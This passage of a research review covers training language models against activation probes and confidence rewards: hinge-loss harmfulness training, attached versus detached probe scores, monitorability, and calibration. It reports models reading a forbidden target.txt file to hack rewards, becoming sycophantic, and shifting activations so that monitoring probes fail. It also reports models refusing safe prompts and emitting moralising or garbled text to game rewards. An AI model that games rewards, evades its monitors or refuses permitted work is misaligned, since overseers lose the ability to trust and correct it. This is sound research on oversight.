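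Their probe is a small neural network that reads the sizes of the outputs of selected attention heads, the components of a model that move information between tokens. They fitted it to pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA and then froze it. It produces a hallucination risk *H* between 0 and 1, and all three parts receive the same reward:

$$R = \alpha\,\text{F1} - \lambda H$$

F1 measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer, and here λ is a fixed weight. The reference answer acts much like the verifier in Countdown, because an answer that only satisfies the probe loses the F1 part of the reward.

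On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stay within the supplied documents, the system produced fewer answers with unsupported claims than the strongest earlier system of this type. The rates were 21% versus 32% with Qwen3-8B, 25% versus 30% with Llama3-8B, and 28% versus 31% with Llama2-13B. The probe was fairly weak, with an AUROC of 0.76 on new TruthfulQA pairs. The Countdown probe was far more accurate but failed when used alone, so a modest probe with an external check may be safer than an excellent probe without one.

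It is less clear how much of the reduction in hallucinations came from the probe, because the earlier system differs in other ways too. Removing the probe from Jia and colleagues' system lowered the average F1 score by 2.6 points on Qwen3-8B. This is better evidence that the probe helped, but F1 doesn't measure hallucination directly. The hallucination rate counts an answer as bad if it contains even one unsupported claim, so a system could lower the rate by writing shorter answers. Counting the claims in each answer, as Prasad and colleagues did, would show whether this happened.

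Jia and colleagues argue that freezing the language model and the probe keeps the reward stable. This is true only if the answer-writing adapter is switched off when the probe takes its readings. Otherwise the readings can drift during training.

Most reinforcement learning against hallucination uses no probe. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reviews several methods and finds that they largely depend on external knowledge to detect errors. One of them, TruthRL, gives different rewards for right answers, hallucinations and expressions of uncertainty. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) retrieves documents, checks the policy's answer against them, and bases the reward on whether the whole answer contains any error. The policy can improve that reward by leaving out anything doubtful, but not by padding an answer with true claims. The method has to check every answer during training.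 Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search for the first 300 steps of their own training would have cost about $344,000, compared with $3,800 for the probes and text checks.

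## Training with gradients through the probe

Yeung and Ramaswamy detached the probe's score, as did Prasad and colleagues, so no gradient flowed through it. Attaching the score lets training change both the text and the activations that the probe reads. The main experiments with attached scores use probes for toxicity, harmfulness, dishonesty and reward hacking, not self-knowledge.

Their results on how well the old probe reads the trained model probably apply to self-knowledge too, because the gradient changes activations in the same way whatever a linear probe detects. A model can always avoid a toxic reply by writing something else, but different wording won't produce a right answer if the model doesn't know one. The results on behaviour therefore carry over only where the model has a similar honest option, such as admitting ignorance or using a fact it already has. Refitting is also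 easier for toxicity and harmfulness probes, whose old labels stay valid, than for P(IK).

### A toxicity penalty and toxicity preferences

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared an attached penalty with a method that uses the probe only to label data. They had a version of Gemma-3-1B with no alignment training reply to toxic online comments. A text classifier labelled the replies, and they fitted linear probes to the average activations over each reply, using 500 replies per probe.

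The first method was supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 samples from a set of toxic comments, with the probe's toxicity probability *p* added to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, p(h)$$

The probe's weights stayed fixed, and gradients flowed through *p* into the model. Wehner and Fritz wanted the model to learn from toxic text without becoming more toxic.

The second method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make one response more probable relative to another. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts. Wehner and Fritz used the reply with the lowest probe score as the preferred response and the one with the highest score as the rejected response. No gradient flowed through the probe. For comparison, they also chose pairs with the text classifier.

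In the table, held-out probes are fitted to the original model but not used in training. Retrained probes are fitted to the model after training. Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
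| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, classifier labels | 11% | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The penalty had almost no effect on behaviour. The toxicity test used 100 prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies. In a separate comparison with ten probes, Wehner and Fritz raised λ from 1 to 1,000, and the toxicity rate moved between 32% and 42% without a clear trend. This is less surprising given that the text is fixed in supervised fine-tuning, so the model can lower the penalty only by changing the activations that text produces.

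The old probe's AUROC was 0.03 lower with the penalty than without it, and retraining the probe recovered the difference. Wehner and Fritz believe that the scores fell but mostly kept their order. If so, a lower cutoff would restore much of the accuracy.

Preference training with probe labels cut toxicity by more than a third, and the probe could still detect it afterward. Toxicity became harder to detect with a probe when the labels came from the text classifier, although that training never involved a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to prefer replies with low probe scores helps preserve its representation of the difference between toxic and non-toxic replies. The classifier-trained model also wrote the fewest toxic replies, so there may have been too few examples to fit and test a probe well. Each condition was a single run, and they describe the results as noisy.

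### The hinge loss

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes a more effective method, in which probes supply the only signal about the unwanted behaviour. The researchers started with two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. A linear probe gives each token a score *z*, which is positive for harmful text. At every step the model writes new responses, and training reduces

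$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \max(0,\; 1 + z_t) \;+\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

where *T* is the set of tokens in those responses. The first part is a hinge loss. A token that scores 2 adds 3 to the sum, one that scores −0.5 adds 0.5, and one that scores −1 or less adds nothing. With several probes, the loss adds up a term like this for each.

The second part penalises departures from the starting model, but only on answers to ordinary requests. This protects the model's general abilities while leaving its answers to harmful prompts free to change. The penalty is averaged over a fixed set of reference answers, whereas the KL penalty used with rewards is averaged over the trained model's own responses.

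The researchers compared frozen probes with probes they updated after every training step. For each update, they ran the same 1,500 labelled answers through the current model and trained the probe further on the new activations. They tried a single linear probe and a set of 16 nonlinear probes, which flagged a token if any probe in the set did.

The next table shows harmfulness on 40 prompts not used in training, measured by StrongREJECT, which scores how much an answer helps with a harmful request from 0 to 1. The last two columns show the AUROC of a new linear probe fitted to each trained model.

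| Training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | New probe, Mistral | New probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Frozen nonlinear set | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Updated nonlinear set | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

When the probes were frozen, the hinge loss fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. Harmfulness fell sharply when the probes were updated. In every case, a linear probe could still detect harmfulness.

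General ability changed less. With the updated linear probe, Mistral's score fell from 0.56 to 0.53 on MMLU and from 0.45 to 0.39 on an instruction-following test, but rose from 0.39 to 0.43 on school maths. Llama lost 0.07 on the instruction-following test and almost nothing on the other two. For each run, the researchers had chosen the least harmful version of the model that kept at least 95% of its average score on these tests.

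Updating the probe during training keeps the model from escaping the loss by shifting all its activations. Suppose harmful answers score 3 and benign ones −3. If a shift lowers every score by 4, harmful answers score −1 and benign ones −7. The hinge loss is now zero, even though the model writes the same text as before and the probe still ranks the two groups perfectly. An updated probe moves its boundary back between the groups, so harmful answers score 3 again and the loss returns. To keep the loss low, the model has to represent harmful and benign text alike or write text that it represents as benign. The high AUROC of the new probes suggests that it mostly did the second.

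For a correctness probe the signs are reversed, so training would push every score up to at least 1. A score of 1 corresponds to a probability of σ(1), or 0.73. If the model still got half of its answers right, the frozen probe's average confidence would be too high by at least 0.23.

### What the models wrote instead

A response could score low on harmfulness and still be a bad answer. When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The selected models trained with updated probes explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses to harmful prompts. Many responses, especially from Mistral, were off-topic or disrupted. One introduced a strategy for writing fake reviews, but the numbered list that followed was blank. Training against a hallucination probe might reward similar behaviour, since a response without factual claims contains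 no false ones.

The change was also easy to undo. The researchers took the Llama model trained with the updated nonlinear set and fine-tuned it on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations, and its harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama, with its usual safety training, stayed at about 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

The honesty experiment is the closest to self-knowledge. It used Qwen3-14B and MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with an updated linear probe, 0.70 with the set of nonlinear probes, and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. The model's answers stayed coherent, and its general ability was about the same. When told to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while a trained version pointed out that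 the animal was real.

In that example, the model already had the right information and only had to use it. The result therefore supports training on a self-knowledge probe when a model has the right information but doesn't use it, such as when it guesses despite internal signs that it lacks the answer. It is not evidence that such training can give a model information it lacks.

The honesty figures are probably a little high, because the researchers picked the best of up to 30 versions of each model using the same 100 prompts on which they report the results. If all 30 were equally honest and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.10 above the average by luck. The errors are probably correlated, which makes the effect smaller, and a rise to 0.75 is too large to explain this way. The researchers report no honesty run with a frozen probe, so frozen and updated probes can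 be compared only on harmfulness.

New honesty probes had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on the kind of data used to fit them. On MASK, the same kind of probe reached only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 after it. Training did little damage, but this kind of probe was already unreliable for the behaviour that MASK measures.

### Reward hacking and sycophancy

Fel and colleagues compared attached and detached scores directly in a reward-hacking task. A 9-billion-parameter model had to reach a target number by arithmetic, knowing only an interval that contained the target. A file named target.txt held the answer, and the prompt told the model not to read it. The honest way to a full reward was to learn that the target was always the lowest number in the interval.

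With the task reward alone, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates. Fel and colleagues then subtracted a probe's score for forbidden actions from the reward. They tried three versions of the score: detached and read from the live policy, attached and read from the live policy, and read from a separate frozen model. With each version, the model almost never opened the file by the end of training and solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly.

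With the attached score, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for the other variants. Guessing gives 0.5. A new linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 on every version of the model. An attached score can therefore improve behaviour while making the original probe nearly useless, so a failed probe alone doesn't show that the model still misbehaves.

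However, balanced accuracy depends on the probe's cutoff. If every score shifts past the old cutoff, balanced accuracy falls to 0.5 even when the ranking is perfect. A simple shift is unlikely to fully explain the result, because the new probe's direction had turned by about 58° in the attached runs and by 41° to 49° in the others, but AUROC would have been a clearer test.

In the sycophancy experiment, Fel and colleagues measured how often a language model changed its answer to a factual question after a user told it the answer was wrong. Ordinary preference training made the model more sycophantic. They added a different kind of penalty, based on how strongly the model's preference for one response over another depended on a sycophancy direction in its activations. They recalculated this direction every ten steps. With the penalty, the model kept most of the benefits of preference training,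 and its sycophancy stayed near its level before that training.

The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new linear probe still scored perfectly. These figures come from one run, and there are no matching figures for ordinary preference training. Duan found a median fall of 0.04 after fine-tuning that used no probe, so the penalty may not have caused this drop. The experiment is also a poor guide to self-knowledge, because developers would usually want a model to rely more on knowing whether it is right.

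### The harmfulness task with a detached reward

Fel and colleagues also repeated the harmfulness experiment from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* with the same two models, data and KL term. In their own method, the score is the whole reward and no gradient flows through it. They took the difference between average activations for harmful and safe answers, and penalised each token based on its own harm score and those of the tokens after it, with later tokens counting less.

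The next table compares the updated linear probe with a detached reward read from a frozen copy of the starting model. The selected versions kept at least 95% of the original general ability and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous. Harmfulness is again measured on the 40 prompts not used for selection.

| Measure | Mistral, start | Mistral, attached | Mistral, detached | Llama, start | Llama, attached | Llama, detached |
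|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| General ability, relative to start | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Safe prompts answered | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Safe prompts answered, new set | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Original probe's AUROC | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

The detached reward produced less harmful output at similar scores on standard tests of general ability, and it kept the original probe working. It also made the models more cautious. Mistral answered only 67% of safe prompts not used in the selection, compared with 91% under the attached loss. The standard tests don't measure unnecessary refusals. With a self-knowledge probe, a model with the same problem would say "I don't know" to questions it could answer.

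The two studies seem to disagree about how cautious the attached loss makes models. The original study found that its models refused at most 6% of safe prompts. In Fel and colleagues' version at the original strength, harmfulness fell to between 0.05 and 0.07 after 50 updates, but the models answered only 36% to 52% of safe prompts. The different measures may explain much of the gap, because an off-topic or garbled response is neither a refusal nor an answer. The studies also tested different versions of the models.

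The lower harmfulness can't all come from detaching the score, because the two methods also use different directions and assign the penalty to tokens differently. Part of the advantage came from a better choice of direction. When Fel and colleagues kept the frozen copy but replaced the difference of averages with a linear probe, the reward worked less well. On prompts where they forced the answer to begin cooperatively, harmfulness was 0.31 to 0.44 with linear probes and 0.02 to 0.04 with the difference of averages.

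The evidence on monitoring is stronger. With an attached score, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 in 50 updates, whether the probe used in training was fixed or updated. A new probe recovered 0.84 to 0.86. When the same probe was used as a detached reward, its AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. In a more direct test, Fel and colleagues added the attached hinge loss to a loss that acted only through the probabilities of the model's words. The original probe's AUROC then dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

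These falls also show that a uniform shift can't be the only change, because it wouldn't affect AUROC. The original study's plots of individual activations cover only the first five training steps, during which the two groups move together. A shift may come first and a loss of ranking later. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it ranked harmful answers below safe ones more often than not, while new probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87.

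Longer training exposed a weakness in the detached reward too: the models learned to score well with useless text. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, the original probe still detected harmful text well, with an AUROC of about 0.85, and harmfulness was 0.01. But the models now responded to harmful prompts with long moralising passages or strings of refusals, and Mistral answered only 40% of safe prompts and Llama 58%.

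### Two meanings of "frozen"

Frozen probes failed in one study and worked well in the other because the studies froze different things. The first froze only the probe's weights, while the model it read kept changing and gradients flowed through the probe's score. The second also froze the model that the probe read, and no gradient could reach that model's activations.

| Probe's weights | Model the probe reads | Gradient through the score | Harmful answers | Original probe |
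|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Live policy | Yes | Mostly remained | Failed |
| Updated | Live policy | Yes | Fell sharply | Failed |
| Updated | Live policy | No | Fell sharply | Kept working |
| Fixed | Starting model | No | Fell sharply | Kept working |

The last two rows had almost the same results, so the choice of reader copy mattered little over 50 updates. The effect on the original probe came from the gradient. When the score was attached, updating the weights affected behaviour because it cancelled the benefit of shifting the activations. When a frozen copy reads the text, the policy can't shift those activations, so a fixed probe can be enough.

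The claim that updated probes preserve monitoring therefore holds only for someone who can fit a new probe, which will still detect harmfulness in the activations when the original does not. Refitting a self-knowledge probe requires current labels, which are plentiful only where a verifier checks every answer. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses the verifier's results and the policy's hidden states to train a small confidence estimator alongside reinforcement learning. Much like an updated probe, the estimator adapts as the policy changes, but its score does not become an optimization target because it has its own parameters and leaves the policy's training unchanged. On Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, it gave better confidence estimates than calibration after training or methods that train confidence within the policy.

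### No measure of calibration

None of the three studies of attached scores reports whether a probe's scores are calibrated. Wehner and Fritz describe their probes as "calibrated", but they mean that they chose the cutoff that was most accurate on 50 examples. The other two report AUROC or balanced accuracy. The hinge loss isn't designed to produce probabilities.

The omission makes sense for harmfulness, where a developer mainly needs to separate good text from bad. It matters more for self-knowledge, because a user may read the score as a probability. Calibration is not hard to measure. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports AUROC, ECE and the Brier score for truthfulness probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally made those probes more accurate, but improved calibration for only one type of probe on one dataset.

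The refit results also don't show whether a probe would catch the harmful answers that the trained model now writes, because in both harmfulness studies the researchers tested the new probes mostly on fixed texts that they ran through the trained model. A self-knowledge probe would need to be tested on the trained model's own mistakes, since training may have made these the hardest to detect.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) show in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* how much a ranking measure can miss, though they studied a model's own confidence rather than a probe. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own outputs for five rounds. Accuracy and the ranking of right answers above wrong ones hardly changed, but the model's confidence became more extreme and its most confident answers became less reliable. They could correct most of this without labels by restoring the average uncertainty of the model's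 predictions to its original level.

A developer could try something similar with a probe by rescaling its scores to their old average. This would work if the scores had drifted while the model's accuracy stayed the same. But if training had made the model more accurate, rescaling would remove a justified rise in confidence. The developer could only tell the two cases apart by checking newly labelled answers.

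## Rewarding confidence with and without the correct answer

Rescaling a probe's scores without labels can't separate a justified rise in confidence from an unjustified one, and neither can a reward that ignores whether the answer is correct. Developers can reward a model for being confident, or for being confident to the degree that it is right. Suppose a model gets a type of question right 30% of the time. The best confidence is 1 if the reward simply rises with confidence, and 0.3 if the reward is for calibration.

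A reward that ignores the correct answers can't reliably move confidence to the right value, 0.3. If the same outputs were marked against a different answer key, under which 90% of them were right, every output would earn the same reward as before. Training would then produce the same confidence, although the right value would now be 0.9.

Most of the experiments below estimate confidence from token probabilities, agreement between samples or the model's stated confidence, rather than with a probe. They are relevant to probes because the argument depends on what training rewards, not on how confidence is estimated.

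### Certainty and agreement as rewards

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, divide label-free rewards of this kind into certainty rewards, given for peaked next-token probabilities, and agreement rewards, given for answers that match the model's other answers to the same question.

A typical certainty reward is self-certainty, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used as the only reward. It measures how far each next-token distribution is from the uniform distribution *U*, averaged over the response:

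$$\text{self-certainty}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

With a vocabulary of two tokens, the value is 0 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. It rises to 0.51 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and to 1.61 for 0.99 and 0.01. The value is the same whether the favoured token is right or wrong.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems with several rewards. LiveCodeBench, in the last column, consists of programming problems, which the training did not include.

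| Reward | MATH500 | School maths | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% |
| Correct answer | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% |

Rewards that never used a correct answer did almost as well on maths as one that did, and self-certainty did better on code. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated where such gains come from by training several models, including the one used in that comparison, with certainty rewards. Accuracy usually rose for about 20 steps and then fell. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500, they also counted right answers that the model had not put in the required format.

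| Training steps | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 205 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 206 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 235 |

The early gain came entirely from formatting, since the total number of right answers fell from 291 to 289. That total then fell to 261. The paper gives 235, but it seems to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers. Words such as "but" and "wait" also became rarer, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the model was settling on its first idea too soon. Models that were fairly certain at the start, such as those tuned to follow instructions, gained little or nothing.

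### A frozen scorer and a live one

Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of calculating self-certainty. When a frozen copy of the starting model calculated the score, the policy learned after about 100 steps to raise it by appending a second, already solved problem to its answer, and accuracy collapsed. Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so easy text raises it. Obvious facts could similarly raise the average score of an answer that contains an invented claim. When the policy being trained calculated the score, training stayed stable.

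This may not contradict the evidence that a frozen reader copy protects a probe, because a frozen scorer can still misjudge a new kind of text, as Gao and colleagues' reward models did. The live scorer's advantage may also be temporary, because He, Zuo and colleagues found that every certainty and agreement reward they tested produced early gains followed by a decline.

Another result from Zhao and colleagues fits the evidence on attached scores more closely. Performance collapsed when they used self-certainty directly as a loss, so that gradients flowed through it, but not when they used it only as a number in the reward.

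Self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better after self-certainty training than after training on correct answers, even though the model had become more certain overall. This comparison doesn't measure calibration, because self-certainty isn't a probability.

### How agreement reinforces wrong answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability *p*. Training samples three answers and rewards those that match the majority. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) shows that the average push on the log-odds of the right answer is then proportional to

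$$F = p\,(1-p)\,(2p-1)$$

This is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below. A right answer that starts with probability 0.6 therefore moves towards 1, and one that starts at 0.4 moves towards 0. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

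For example, suppose the model initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 70 of 100 such questions and 0.4 on the other 30. Accuracy rises from 54% to 70%, because the model ends up always giving the answer that started at 0.6. The average probability it assigns to its own answers rises from 0.52 to 1, so it ends up overconfident by 0.30. AUROC falls from 0.69 to 0.5, because every answer now has the same confidence, which therefore can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

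Real training can also destroy accuracy. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that the agreement reward jumped just as accuracy on new problems collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on science problems that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a rotating wheel. It earned the full reward because all of its samples agreed.

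Sharpening each question separately can't explain why a model gives the same answer to all of them, or why the number of questions matters. He, Zuo and colleagues found that training on up to 128 problems was stable, whereas training on 512 or more consistently went wrong.

Ding explains both with a model in which the problems share a parameter. Let *z*<sub>i</sub> be the log-odds of one of two answers to problem *i*, *N* the number of problems, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the shared parameter. Then

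$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}\,F(z_i) + \eta\,\lambda^2\,\langle F\rangle$$

where ⟨*F*⟩ is the average push over all the problems. Each problem's own parameter gets only a 1/*N* share of the training, while the shared parameter collects the signal from every problem. If half of the problems favour each answer, the average push is zero. But a small chance imbalance grows for as long as the model is undecided, which here means probabilities between about 0.21 and 0.79. With more problems, each one takes longer to leave this range, so the imbalance has more time to grow.

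In one simulation, the critical number was about 540 problems. Above it, the reward went to 1 and accuracy fell to chance. Halving λ roughly quadruples the critical number.

Ding then trained a small transformer to identify which half of a six-digit string has the larger sum, again with agreement as the reward. A version with no parameter that could push every answer the same way never collapsed, and adding such a parameter back restored the collapse. The theory predicted individual cases less well. In one condition that should have been safe under the theory, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced did not preserve accuracy. The network gave both answers about equally often, but in a pattern unrelated to the task.

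A similar imbalance may have contributed to the Countdown collapse. Learning to write "step by step" raises a probe's score on every problem, while learning to solve one puzzle helps mainly with similar puzzles.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Once the correct answer is available, a reward can make honest confidence the best policy. Suppose an answer is right with probability *p* and the model reports a confidence of *q*. The Brier penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

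$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model's report affects only (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The table shows the case *p* = 0.7 for this score and for a reward that looks equally reasonable, which equals *q* for a right answer and 1 − *q* for a wrong one.

| Reported confidence | Brier penalty if right | Brier penalty if wrong | Expected Brier penalty | Expected linear reward |
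|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The Brier penalty is lowest at the true probability. The linear reward is highest at 1, so it encourages overconfidence even though it uses the correct answer.

The Brier penalty has a loophole when the model also chooses its answer. The remaining term, *p*(1 − *p*), is zero when *p* is zero, so a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for a right answer:

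$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

Here *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With honest confidence, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². An answer that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it doesn't work here because its penalty has no upper limit. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success would earn an average of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0.

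### Results with a Brier term

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so many questions were hard or impossible to answer from the text. The model wrote its answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, then its confidence in the answer. The next table compares this method with ordinary training on correctness, and with two confidence estimators fitted afterwards to the ordinary model. The "elsewhere" columns are averages over six datasets not used in training.

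| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Correctness only, plus second language model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
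| Correctness and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The Brier term made the model well calibrated on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On other datasets it also did better than the alternatives, but its ECE of 0.21 was still large enough that a user who took the stated confidence literally would often be misled.

The linear probe's ECE of 0.10 on HotpotQA looks respectable, but its AUROC of 0.55 means it hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues tried only a linear probe on the final layer, so this result isn't strong evidence against probes in general.

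On maths, the Brier term reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy was 72.7% with the term and 72.9% without it. The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the ordinary HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

When models state their confidence, they use only a few round numbers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this persists even when the reward penalises miscalibration, because a model that never states 0.35 never gets rewarded for it. Fine-tuning on a wider spread of confidences before reinforcement learning helps.

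### How GRPO can undo a proper score

The training algorithm can distort even a good reward. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division makes models overconfident when they predict uncertain outcomes.

For example, suppose predictions are rewarded with the Brier score, an event happens 70% of the time, and half of the predictions in a group are 0.7 and half are 0.9. When the event happens, 0.9 scores 0.08 higher than 0.7. When it doesn't, 0.7 scores 0.32 higher. On average 0.7 scores higher, because 0.3 × 0.32 is greater than 0.7 × 0.08. Dividing the group's scores by their standard deviation makes the two differences the same size, so 0.9 then has the higher average because it scores better 70% of the time.

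Bereket and Leskovec tested this with the logarithmic score, first on simulated events and then by training Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments.

| Training | ECE, simulated | AUROC, simulated | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |

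In the simulation, GRPO learned to predict 0.01 or 0.99 for almost everything. Accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 was the same for all three methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The gene result is somewhat unfair to GRPO because it comes from late in training, after validation performance had begun to fall.

### Confidence targets in the prompt

The same division explains why an earlier attempt failed to let users set the required confidence. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) put a target *p* in the prompt, and the model either answers or declines. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *p*/(1 − *p*), so answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds *p*. In the earlier attempt, Wu and colleagues trained a model this way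 with GRPO, but the target did not affect its behavior.

Suppose a model declines in six of eight attempts and answers wrongly in the other two. At a target of 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1, and at 0.9 it loses 9. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73 at both targets, so the target makes no difference. Without the division, the advantages are −0.75 and −6.75. He, He and colleagues found that most groups contained only one or two different rewards, as in this example.

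They removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, which would otherwise have dominated training. For a 4-billion-parameter model, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of declined questions from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still below the target of 0.9.

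The largest shortfall was on SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts. A 30-billion-parameter model got 8% of these questions right when it had to answer them all. The reported shortfalls imply that when it could decline, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it answered. It had learned to decline much more often than a model trained only on correctness, but it could hardly tell which of its answers were right.

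A reward for declining can also be too high. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model that solved 70% of school maths problems when it tried. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0.8 for "I don't know", answering earns an average of only 0.70, so the model can gain by declining everything, including problems it would almost certainly solve. When the reward for declining was high enough, their models ended up answering at most 20% of the problems. This never happened when answering had the higher average reward.

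### Refitting a P(IK) head on current answers

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) with a cross-entropy loss, which is a proper scoring rule. Refitting the head on checked answers from the current policy therefore pulls its scores towards that policy's success rate.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, built something close to this into reinforcement learning. The model ends each response with one of two reserved tokens, and its confidence is the probability of one relative to the other. Gradients flow through this confidence into the model, but a squared-error loss pulls it towards a mixture of the verifier's result for that response and the average result for the question, instead of always upwards. They report better accuracy and calibration on maths and code than with methods that train stated confidence.

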